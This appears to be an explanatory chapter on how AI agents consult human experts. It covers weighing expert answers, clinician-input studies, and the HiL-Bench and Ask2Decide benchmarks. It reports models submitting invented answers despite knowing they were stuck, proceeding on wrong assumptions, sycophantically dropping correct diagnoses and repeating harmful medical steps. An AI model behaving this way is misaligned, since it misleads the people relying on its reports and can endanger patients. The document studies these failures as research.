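A centre could test for this by giving some of the alerts its agent labels harmless to an analyst who hasn't seen the agent's draft. Comparing their conclusions would show how often that label is wrong, and the analyst would get practice at investigating without the draft.

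## Using the expert's answer

When the service owner in the payments case blames the fraud rule, the agent should treat the answer as evidence and weigh it by how much more likely the owner is to blame the rule when it is at fault than when it isn't.

An owner who is right 90% of the time blames the rule in 90% of the cases where the rule is the cause and in 10% of the cases where the release is. That answer is nine times as likely if the rule is the cause, so the agent multiplies its odds on the rule by nine, from 4:6 to 36:6. This raises the rule's probability from 0.4 to 0.86. If the owner is right 65% of the time, the multiplier is 65/35, or about 1.9, and the probability rises only to 0.55. The rule becomes the leading hypothesis in both cases, but at 0.55 the agent has good reason to keep investigating.

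Many useful answers report facts rather than opinions about the cause. Suppose the fraud analyst replies that the £50 limit was a typing mistake. The agent then has to estimate how likely that reply would be under each hypothesis. If it expects 60% of the rule changes that cause refusals to be mistakes, but only 10% of the harmless ones, the reply multiplies the odds that the rule is the cause by six and raises its probability to 0.8. The analyst only needs to remember what they meant to type, and doesn't need to be good at diagnosing payment failures.

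### When the expert has heard the agent's theory

Suppose the owner names the release as the cause. If the owner is right 90% of the time and hasn't heard the agent's view, this answer raises the probability that the release is the cause from 0.6 to 0.93. But suppose the agent first explained why it suspected the release. The owner might then name the release 95% of the time when it is the cause and 50% of the time when it isn't. The same answer would then raise the probability only to 0.74, because the owner would often name the release even when it wasn't the cause.

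Such an owner is right 77% of the time overall, and the value of asking falls from 15 minutes to 8.5. But only the owner's agreement becomes weaker evidence. If the owner hears the theory and still blames the rule, the probability that the rule is at fault rises to 0.87, slightly higher than if the owner had never heard the theory. An agent that has revealed its view should therefore treat agreement as weak evidence and disagreement as strong evidence.

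The agent also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The owner may blame the rule because refusals began ten minutes after it changed, but the agent already used that timing to arrive at 0.4. The on-call engineer may also agree with the owner only because the two have talked. If each is right 90% of the time and they judged separately, their agreement would raise the probability that the rule is the cause to 0.98, but it stays at 0.86 if the engineer is only repeating the owner. The agent can often find out where an opinion came from by asking, "What makes you think so?"

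Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) analyse the general case in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* and conclude that once a person's errors and an AI's overlap too much, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 4% of cases, so someone who always knew which to believe would be right 96% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong in about 17% of cases, and that person would be right about 83% of the time. These limits apply to combining finished answers, and the pair may exceed them if one tells the other something new in conversation.

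### How models respond to a clinician's opinion

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a clinician's input changes models' answers. It used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test eight models in 21 configurations, such as GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps, first from the case alone and then with a clinician's list as well.

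The clinician's list had two versions. The expert version contained the correct diagnosis, some plausible alternatives and sensible next steps. For the other version, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced doctor might make. They instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

Correct input from a clinician raised the share of the models' lists that contained the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every configuration improved. Some of this gain was copying, since the right diagnosis was on the clinician's list. Wrong input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and no drop for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning.

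Some loss from wrong input is unavoidable, because an agent that gives proper weight to an owner who is right 90% of the time will sometimes accept the owner's mistakes. On these averages, a model would gain from clinicians' input as long as more than about a fifth of the clinicians were right, although the copying makes that figure look more favorable than it is.

Doctors rated 246 of the mistaken next steps as potentially harmful. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated at least 78% of these steps in every severity class, including those that could kill the patient. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps and 11% of the potentially fatal ones.

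In a second experiment, the model chose a diagnosis and a clinician then argued for a different one. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had been wrong, and for a plausible but wrong one if it had been right.

| Model | Changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one | Gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
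| Qwen3 80B without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

After an argument with GPT-4o, the final diagnosis is almost always the clinician's, so the model's agreement is no evidence that the clinician is right. GPT-5 with reasoning was better at telling good arguments from bad. It was roughly four times as likely to change its diagnosis when the clinician was right as when the clinician was wrong, while GPT-5 without reasoning was about twice as likely. But even with reasoning, GPT-5 kept nearly three quarters of its wrong diagnoses, so an agent like that would waste much of what its experts tell it.

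When the clinician explained a wrong diagnosis instead of merely asserting it, GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a right diagnosis more often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often (43% with an explanation, 74% without). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as authoritative but examine an argument critically, though they didn't test this.

### Instructions that helped

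Lopez and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One told the model that the clinician was inexperienced. Another added a statement by the clinician that began, "I am not confident in my reasoning". The third combined the first two. All three changes recovered the right diagnoses that wrong input had removed from the models' lists, and none reduced the benefit of correct input.

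The changes did less to stop the models from repeating the most dangerous advice. The share of mildly harmful steps that the models repeated fell from 53% to 21%, but the share of potentially fatal steps fell only from 30% to 24%. One of the changes made GPT-5 do worse on potentially fatal steps.

Running the model repeatedly worked better for those steps. When the researchers kept only steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps fell from 32% to 5%. This also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps and required 20 times as much computing.

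The simplest lesson is that a consulting agent should ask experts how sure they are and record their reply with the answer. Marking every expert as unsure did no harm in these tests, but it would misrepresent an analyst who remembers exactly what they typed. A builder can also have ordinary software multiply the recorded estimates, so that the result doesn't depend on how easily the model is swayed in conversation.

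### Whether the person improves the result at all

All this assumes that the expert's judgement is worth having. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

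The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns, using AI systems that were right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

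Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. An update on generative AI by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draws on 420 papers, and its results are much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure is based on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers.

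*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2026) reports a randomised study with a stronger model and more realistic work. The cases came from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, specialists had rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. Each of 101 American generalist physicians then wrote plans for six cases. They could use ordinary reference sources but no AI for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and use anything they liked for the other two.

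The physicians' plans scored higher when AI was available, but still lower than those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used the GPT-5.4 chat sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate steps it suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their original plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

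The physicians must therefore have contributed useful steps that GPT-5.4 had missed. However, the combined plan is hypothetical, and the scoring favours it because omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors by the AI systems in the benchmark, so joining two lists is bound to help. An investigating agent can still add the expert's suspected causes to its own list and test them all. This may solve the case, and each bad suggestion uses only a few queries.

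Some have concluded that AI should work without the human expert. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in which Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians, having a physician correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They rely on the 2024 meta-analysis and a review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Neal Khosla runs a health company, Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

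In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies that most of this evidence concerns steps in care, such as making a diagnosis or following a guideline, and that better steps don't always make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. This is a good reason to doubt that AI alone would give better care, and equally a reason to doubt studies that favour teams, because they measure the same steps.

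Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI models were the most accurate, because people and models made different kinds of errors. The study used written case descriptions, not patients. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that people with a language model did not always beat the model alone, and calls the evidence highly uncertain.

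### New information and second opinions

An expert can give the agent information it lacks or a second judgement on evidence it already has. The studies of human and AI combinations overwhelmingly tested second judgements. The physicians in the NOHARM study read the same case descriptions as GPT-5.4. In over 95% of the combinations in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments in the meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of the task.

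Unlike a system that hands its conclusion to a person who may misjudge it, a consulting agent weighs the expert's answer itself and can ask for facts that appear in no record. A fraud analyst who says they typed £50 by mistake helps the agent even if they are bad at diagnosis, because better reasoning alone could not have revealed what the analyst meant to type.

There is less direct evidence about answers that add information. In Kiyani and colleagues' experiments, supplying missing test results and facts about a home often changed the outcome, but these came from a dataset or a simulated person. At the university security centre, analysts knew that encrypted tunnels were ordinary on their network, but nobody independently checked whether they were right to close those alerts. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. This fits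 the same explanation, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

*Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. This is closer to a consultation because the physicians were helping the AI. The study had few cases, and it doesn't establish that an agent would benefit from choosing its own questions.

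Another criticism of the meta-analyses is that the studies they cover gave people too little chance to improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and finds that most of them overlooked design features that help people learn. An engineer who works with the same agent for a year may become much better at spotting its mistakes than a volunteer who uses it for a single session.

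An agent should be more selective about asking for judgements than about asking for facts. It should ask for a second judgement where it is weak and the person is strong. A record of the agent's accuracy on different kinds of problem makes this possible, and Ghosh and colleagues publish one for Diviner, Meta's agent. Diviner found the exact cause in 55% of failures in infrastructure, hardware and networks, but in only 25% of those involving the rollout of experiments. A second opinion from the engineer who ran the experiment is therefore likely to be worth more than one about a broken network link.

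### Authority doesn't rest on accuracy alone

The service owner would still have the right to decide whether to withdraw a release even if a future agent found the right cause 99% of the time and engineers who reviewed its diagnoses made them slightly worse. The owner has to answer for the service, and a correct diagnosis doesn't settle the choice between competing interests, such as how many honest customers the company is willing to refuse in order to stop fraud.

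*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists accountability among the things people contribute, because an AI system "cannot bear responsibility". In its summary of the *JAMA* essay, the medical reference service epocrates notes that medical regulation and liability also currently assume a supervising human, and that nobody has yet created a way to pay for care without a clinician.

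This reply is sound, but people sometimes claim too much for it. Laws can change, so the fact that the owner is accountable today doesn't settle who should be. An owner with the right to decide may also be bad at diagnosis. If the owner overrules sound diagnoses on a hunch, customers suffer whether or not the owner takes the blame. A team can let the owner choose the action while keeping the agent's diagnosis on record and checking later who was right about the cause.

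Few researchers have tested how well accountability works in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, finds that the studies often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely measure either.

### Recording an answer and checking it

Before using an answer, the agent should confirm who gave it. An estimate of the analyst's accuracy doesn't apply to a colleague who replies on the analyst's behalf. The agent should also ask whether the person saw or did what they describe, or heard about it from someone else. In a security investigation, an intruder may control the account the reply came from, so the agent should confirm an important answer through a second channel. If the person gives permission for an action, the agent has to check that they have the authority to give it.

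The agent should then save the answer in a form that a later reader can judge. Diviner stores evidence separately from the text its models write, and gives each item a source, a time range and a scope. A similar record of the analyst's reply might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question as sent | Did you mean to set the limit to £50? |
| Answer, word for word | "No, it should still be £500." |
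| Who answered, and when | The fraud analyst, from their own account, at 09:12 |
| How they know | They made the change themselves |
| How sure they are | Certain |
| What they had seen | Both possible causes and the evidence, without the agent's odds |
| What the answer supports | The change was a mistake |
| What it leaves open | Whether the change caused the refusals |

The last two rows matter because an agent can easily turn "the change was a mistake" into "the mistake caused the refusals". The row about what the analyst had seen lets the agent, or any reviewer, judge how independent the answer was.

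Next, the agent should work out what else would be true if the answer were right, and look for it. If the £50 limit caused the refusals, the refused payments should be larger than £50. In the earlier example, the agent found that most of them were, which is twice as likely if the limit was the cause. The analyst's reply had already raised the probability that the rule was the cause to 0.8, and this finding would raise it to 0.89. The agent can count both the reply and the finding because the analyst's memory of the edit has nothing to do with the size of the refused payments. If the service owner had blamed the rule after looking at those same payments, the agent should count the pattern only once.

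When a check contradicts the expert, the agent should say so. It can show the analyst the refused payments from cards that had paid before and ask whether they change the answer. The analyst may attribute them to how the system treats replaced cards, or may realise that the limit can't explain every refusal. The agent would miss either explanation if it dropped the subject to be agreeable.

If the agent and the expert still disagree, the record should contain both views and the reasons for each. Repeating an answer more firmly adds no evidence, so the agent shouldn't adjust its view any further in response. Diviner marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved and leaves conflicting evidence visible in its final report. Once the team establishes the true cause, the agent can note whether the expert was right, which improves its estimate of the expert's reliability for the next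 question.

### Reusing answers in later investigations

Saving answers can spare experts from explaining the same thing twice, but an old answer may be wrong for a new incident. Diviner therefore uses past incidents only to suggest hypotheses, and only evidence from the current incident can support a finding. Software condenses each reviewed incident into a short description of its setting, symptoms, cause, remedy and the evidence that distinguished it from similar failures. When a new incident begins, Diviner searches these descriptions for similar symptoms.

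Ghosh and colleagues chose not to give the agent full incident reports. A report mixes what people knew at the time with what they learned afterwards, and reading it can bias the agent towards the cause of that earlier incident.

Changes to Diviner's shared procedures go through a stricter process. After an incident, software compares the saved investigation with the cause that engineers confirmed. When the same gap recurs, the software proposes the smallest change that would close it, such as a new diagnostic check. It then replays past incidents with and without the change, using the data available at the time. If the change improves the results without making anything else materially worse, the engineer who owns the procedure decides whether to adopt it.

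In more than 100 rounds, this process produced about 30 proposals for new procedures. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. Procedures scored 20% to 40% higher after an update, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the incidents were few and their mix changed, so the updates may not have caused the improvement.

There are better signs that experts' written knowledge helps. In groups that had added their own procedures, engineers resolved incidents about 52% faster when they used Diviner. In groups that hadn't, the difference was between 0% and 10%. Incidents were not randomly assigned to Diviner, so staffing or the type of incident may explain part of the gap. In a controlled comparison, Diviner scored 11 percentage points higher on finding the exact cause than a general-purpose agent with the same underlying model. That comparison tested all of Diviner's features together,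 so it doesn't isolate the effect of the experts' knowledge.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a simpler system, tried with eight engineers at Amazon Web Services. A runbook is a set of written instructions for dealing with known problems. For the first eight weeks, an agent read the runbook and commented on each new support ticket. For the next nine, it also compared its first comment with the actual solution once the ticket closed, and suggested additions to the runbook. Engineers reviewed every edit.

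The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it. The runbook grew from about 61,000 to 82,000 words. D'Antonio and Xie also report that problems took less time to resolve, but their weekly figures don't support this. From the first phase to the second, the average time a ticket stayed open rose from 4.2 to 4.7 days for automatic alarms and from 7.8 to 9.6 days for customer tickets.

The agent's suggestions didn't lead to more frequent updates either. The paper's text gives 28 updates in 17 weeks, but its weekly tables add up to 49, with 28 in the first phase, before the agent suggested any edits, and 21 in the second, when there were twice as many tickets. Updates per ticket fell from 0.36 to 0.14. The engineers may have been too busy, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the agent. It does suggest that drafting an edit isn't enough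 if nobody has time to review it.

In the study, the agent once suggested checking a log file that didn't exist, and a reviewer caught the error. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own feedback, because it can convince itself that a wrong suggestion is right. An agent that saves its interpretation of an expert's answer and later reads it as the expert's own words would make the same mistake.

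Saved answers also go out of date at different rates. What the analyst meant to type at 08:50 will never change, but the way the fraud system treats replaced cards might change with the next release. In the payments case, the team could save the fact about replaced cards with the analyst's name and a date to recheck it. It could also add a check for recent changes to fraud limits to the agent's procedure for refused payments. The conclusion that a limit caused the refusals belongs only in the record of that incident, because next time the cause may be the release.

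## Testing and training an agent to ask well

A team can test whether an agent asks well by replaying a past incident with a fact missing. In the payments case, the team would remove every record of the correct fraud limit, give that fact to a person or program playing the fraud analyst, and start the agent with the 09:00 alert. The agent passes if it notices that the fact is missing, asks the analyst and uses the answer to reach the right result.

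### Building the gaps

The missing fact has to be one the agent can't guess. If the agent only has to say whether the change was a mistake, an agent that always assumes a mistake may pass by luck. The old limit of £500 is also an obvious guess. The team could decide instead that the analyst meant to type £460, and require the agent to report the correct limit.

The gap should also appear only as the agent works. If the instructions state that the intended limit is unknown, the agent doesn't have to notice this itself. It should have to find the 08:50 change first and then realise that no record explains it.

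Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, applied both rules to 300 tasks that strong models could already solve. Half are software repairs, and half ask the agent to answer a question by writing a database query in SQL. Experts inserted 1,131 blockers, nearly four per task. A blocker is a problem with the available information that the agent can't resolve by itself. About 42% are missing facts, 36% ambiguities and 22% contradictions. In one task, the user asks for "overcrowded" schools, but neither the database nor its documentation defines the term. The experts rejected any blocker with a common default, such as three retries, because an experienced developer would guess it.

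Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the test's public page, describes two further checks. Models that can't ask questions must have a pass rate below 5%, which shows that agents can't get around the blockers. When models are given every answer in advance, at least one must reach 85%, which shows that the tasks aren't too hard for some other reason. A team that builds its own test can run the same checks by replaying each incident once without the analyst and once with complete records.

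A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human. It compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the exact answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". When the researchers compared its decisions with human labels, they found that it had wrongly rejected 9% of the valid questions.

### Scoring missed and needless questions

HiL-Bench scores questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

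Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent can't earn a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything or by staying quiet. Suppose an agent faces five blockers and asks 50 questions, four of which each target a different blocker. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the other four answers has 100% precision and 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%.

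Recall is roughly the opposite of the missed-support error, except that it counts missing facts instead of cases. Ask-F1 gives the same weight to a gap that would waste 50 minutes as to one that would waste five. Because every HiL-Bench task has blockers, the benchmark can't show whether an agent avoids asking questions when it already has everything it needs. To test this, a team should include some incidents with nothing missing and count the questions the agent asks in them.

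The benchmark's other measure, Pass@3, is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three attempts. It can be much lower than recall because the agent usually needs every answer to solve a task. An agent with an 80% chance of asking about each of four blockers will ask about all four in 41% of attempts.

### The results from spring 2026

With complete information, the models in the first tests solved 75% to 89% of the tasks. The table shows how some of them did when they had to decide whether to ask, and the last column gives the same models' scores in the public ranking in early December 2026. Newer models have overtaken all of them.

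| Model | Pass@3, spring | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | December ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% | 39.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% | 41.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% | 38.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% | 35.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% | 18.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% | 9.67 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4.33 |

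The researchers examined more than 3,600 failed attempts and found that each model family tended to fail differently. The earlier GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. GPT-5.3 Codex asked only 1.0 to 1.5 questions per task and otherwise proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions. In the payments case, such a model would treat the £50 limit as intended and never mention it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected more gaps but often asked about them too broadly to get an answer. This was mainly a problem in the database tasks, where it asked 6.6 questions per task and only 36% of them targeted a blocker.

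Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report that on database tasks it did this in nine of 20 "alignment failures" (45%) when it had no way to ask for help, and in eight of 20 when it could ask. Alignment failures are cases where a model pursues the wrong goal or invents information. Being able to ask made little difference, but the numbers are small.

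These failures need different remedies. An easier way to ask won't help a model that doesn't detect the gap. A model that detects the gap but continues anyway might do better if the software let it submit a result marked "unresolved".

### The ranking in December 2026

In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking with 79.67. Meta released the model in October and described it as one of its most capable (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 followed with 77.33, Grok 4.7 with 76.00 and Muse Ember 1.0 with 74.00. The margins of error are more than four points, so the order of these four is uncertain. The text on the ranking page still describes the spring results, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model, at 24%.

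The ranking doesn't label its scores, but they are almost certainly Pass@3. Nearly all of them correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 tasks), and the margins of error match those expected for a percentage of 300 tasks. The scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex are also close to their Pass@3 scores from spring and far below their Ask-F1 scores.

Four of the models in the table gained 11 to 15 points between spring and December, too much to be chance, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex hardly moved. A released model doesn't improve by itself, so something else must have changed, but Scale Labs gives no reason on the page. The gap within the December ranking is therefore a fairer measure of progress. Muse Wonder is 38 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the spring models, in that ranking, compared with 51 points ahead of the best spring score. Even 38 points is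 a very large gain in about half a year.

The new scores come close to what the spring models achieved with complete information, but they need to be read with care. An agent in a real incident doesn't get three attempts. If an agent solves 79.67% of tasks at least once in three independent attempts, its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 41% to 80%, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The ranking also gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show how many needless questions the top models ask. And 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so developers can train on them.

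The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products, which have their own instructions and question tools. With standard settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. When the researchers added a second question tool and detailed guidance on when to ask, Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code only to 15%.

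The two products responded to different instructions. Telling Codex that it "MUST ask" or fail raised its average from 0.5 questions to 4.7, while Claude Code asked only 0.9 more. Claude Code improved when the researchers stopped it from treating patterns in the code as answers, but the same change made no difference to Codex. A builder who copies an instruction from one product to another should therefore test it again. Telling an agent that it must ask is also bound to look good on HiL-Bench, where something is always missing, but could be a nuisance in a company where most investigations need no help.

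### Training a model to ask

The HiL-Bench researchers also used the benchmark to train a model. A single Ask-F1 score at the end of a task gives little indication of which questions were good, so they split the reward into three parts:

- +0.3 for each question that targets a blocker
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats an earlier one
- at the end, the share of the task's blockers that the model asked about.

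Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others. They report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more tasks, although training did not reward it for solving them. Training only on database tasks also improved the model's questions in software tasks, and vice versa, with smaller gains.

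Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. A simpler explanation is that it learned to expect gaps, since every training task had several and both kinds of task used the same question tool. Giving the trained model tasks without gaps and counting its questions would help separate the two explanations.

A builder can calculate in advance how readily a reward will make an agent ask questions. In a task with four blockers, a question gains 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage if it addresses a blocker, and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of addressing a blocker is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. At that threshold, the agent asks between five and six needless questions for each useful one.

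*PACT* (2026), a system for robots that assist people, uses a stricter reward. The robot earns 1 for rightly acting alone and loses 1 for acting alone when it should have asked. A necessary question earns 1 − c, where c is the penalty for asking, and an unnecessary one loses c. If a question is necessary with probability p, asking earns p − c on average and acting alone earns 1 − 2p, so the robot should ask when p is above (1 + c)/3, which is 40% when c is 0.2.

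Neither threshold suits every organisation. In the payments case, a wrong conclusion wastes 50 minutes and a question takes 5, so if the expert is always right, asking saves time on average whenever the agent has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. An agent trained with the robot's reward would ask far too rarely in that case.

Rewarding an agent for asking about a listed blocker also requires someone to write the list. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards a question by how much the reply raises the probability of the right answer. A reference model, fixed during training, estimates this probability before and after the reply, and the reward is the logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first. If an analyst's reply raises the probability of the true cause from 0.4 to 0.8, the question earns log 2, or about 0.69. This could work for past incidents with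 a confirmed cause. It would still need a penalty for interrupting someone, because a reply can be informative even if the same fact was in the logs.

Rewards can't reinforce questions that the model never asks. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method for training models for team discussions. The method adds a few demonstrations when asking for information would be the best move but the model rarely does it.

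### Asking about the facts that matter

A missing fact may make no difference to a decision even if the agent cannot guess it. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that measures whether agents can tell which missing facts matter. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which a human operator knows facts that are missing from the records. Because each task is a mathematical optimisation problem, software can calculate how much worse the plan could be if the agent doesn't know a fact. It looks for the plan that does least badly whether or not the fact is true. If one plan is best either way, knowing the fact would not improve the agent's decision.

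In one task, two vehicles collect passengers and must return by set times. The first vehicle's 10:00 deadline changes the best plan, while the second's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important but does not. The researchers call such a look-alike a twin. In another task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers a sweet factory's best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the agent gains nothing by asking for it.

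Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. In most of the largest tasks, they showed no preference for the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task in those tasks and learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

The table compares the four models on both benchmarks. "Loss" is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out.

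| Model | HiL-Bench, December | Ask2Decide, questions per task | First plan unworkable | Loss, first plan | Loss with all facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.33 | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.33 | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 56.33 | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.47 | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |

GLM-5.3 Flash solves more than half of the HiL-Bench tasks, which is almost impossible without asking questions, yet it asked hardly any in Ask2Decide. The two tests use different instructions and software, which could explain the difference. A good score on either test is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will behave in an investigation.

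Tang and colleagues score the first plan because the agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong. After up to two rejections, GLM-5.3 Flash reduced its loss from 0.98 to 0.62 while asking almost no questions. Similarly, a team that scores only the agent's final conclusion may give it credit for catching errors that the engineers caught.

The payments team could add a twin to its own test by including a second rule change at 08:45 that applies only to gift cards, which none of the refused payments used. An agent that asks about both changes has noticed the gaps but hasn't worked out which change could explain the refusals.

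### When the agent has somewhere else to look

An investigating agent usually has records to search before it asks anyone. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much access to such records can affect a test. The agent in the study writes input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground processes such as carbon dioxide storage. The researchers removed up to 184 values from the descriptions of eight tasks and gave the agent a tool for consulting a supervisor, played by a language model that had the complete descriptions.

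The agent consulted the supervisor in only two of 64 trials. The instructions for the first 32 trials encouraged it to infer what it could. Removing that wording for the other 32 made no difference, as the agent consulted the supervisor once in each set. Instead of asking, it read hundreds of example files and copied values from similar simulations. In one task the researchers checked, 15 of the 26 missing values appeared in other examples.

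Ho and colleagues conclude that the examples served as an easier substitute for the supervisor, and that a test of consultation has to remove such substitutes. HiL-Bench removes them, and the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scores 47.81 on it. But the examples weren't as good as the supervisor. With complete descriptions, the better-equipped version of the agent wrote files that scored 0.92 for similarity to the correct ones, compared with about 0.83 when values were missing. The comparison is rough because the higher figure seems to cover more tasks. The supervisor had the missing values, so a few questions might have raised the lower score.

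An archive of past incidents can also keep an agent from asking an expert. If a faulty release caused last month's refusals, the agent may find that report and not ask anyone about the fraud rule. A realistic test should keep the archive and include some old reports that look relevant but give the wrong answer. The team can then count how often the agent asks, how often it finds a valid record, and how often it copies an invalid one.

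In a small experiment, an AI scientist agent scored lower when it had to ask questions that brought it no information. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini, an old and small model, ten research tasks that ran from an idea to a written report. Without a question tool, the agent scored 0.39. With the tool and some encouragement to use it, the agent asked one question across all ten tasks and scored 0.36. When the instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24.

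The only reply the agent received was an automatic message telling it to continue. The experiment therefore measures the disruption from asking questions without any benefit from answers, and ten tasks are too few for the exact scores to be very reliable. Still, it shows that offering a tool and describing good questions may not be enough to make an agent ask. Of the 92 questions the agent was forced to ask, 71% were requests for an assessment of its work and only 4% were requests for a correction.

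### What a simulated expert can't test

HiL-Bench simulates a single human who is always available, always right and never tired of questions. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the agent can choose between a fraud analyst and an on-call engineer, wait for a reply, or recognise a mistaken one. Most of the blockers concern what a task requires, so the agent usually asks for clarification, and the reply is correct by definition.

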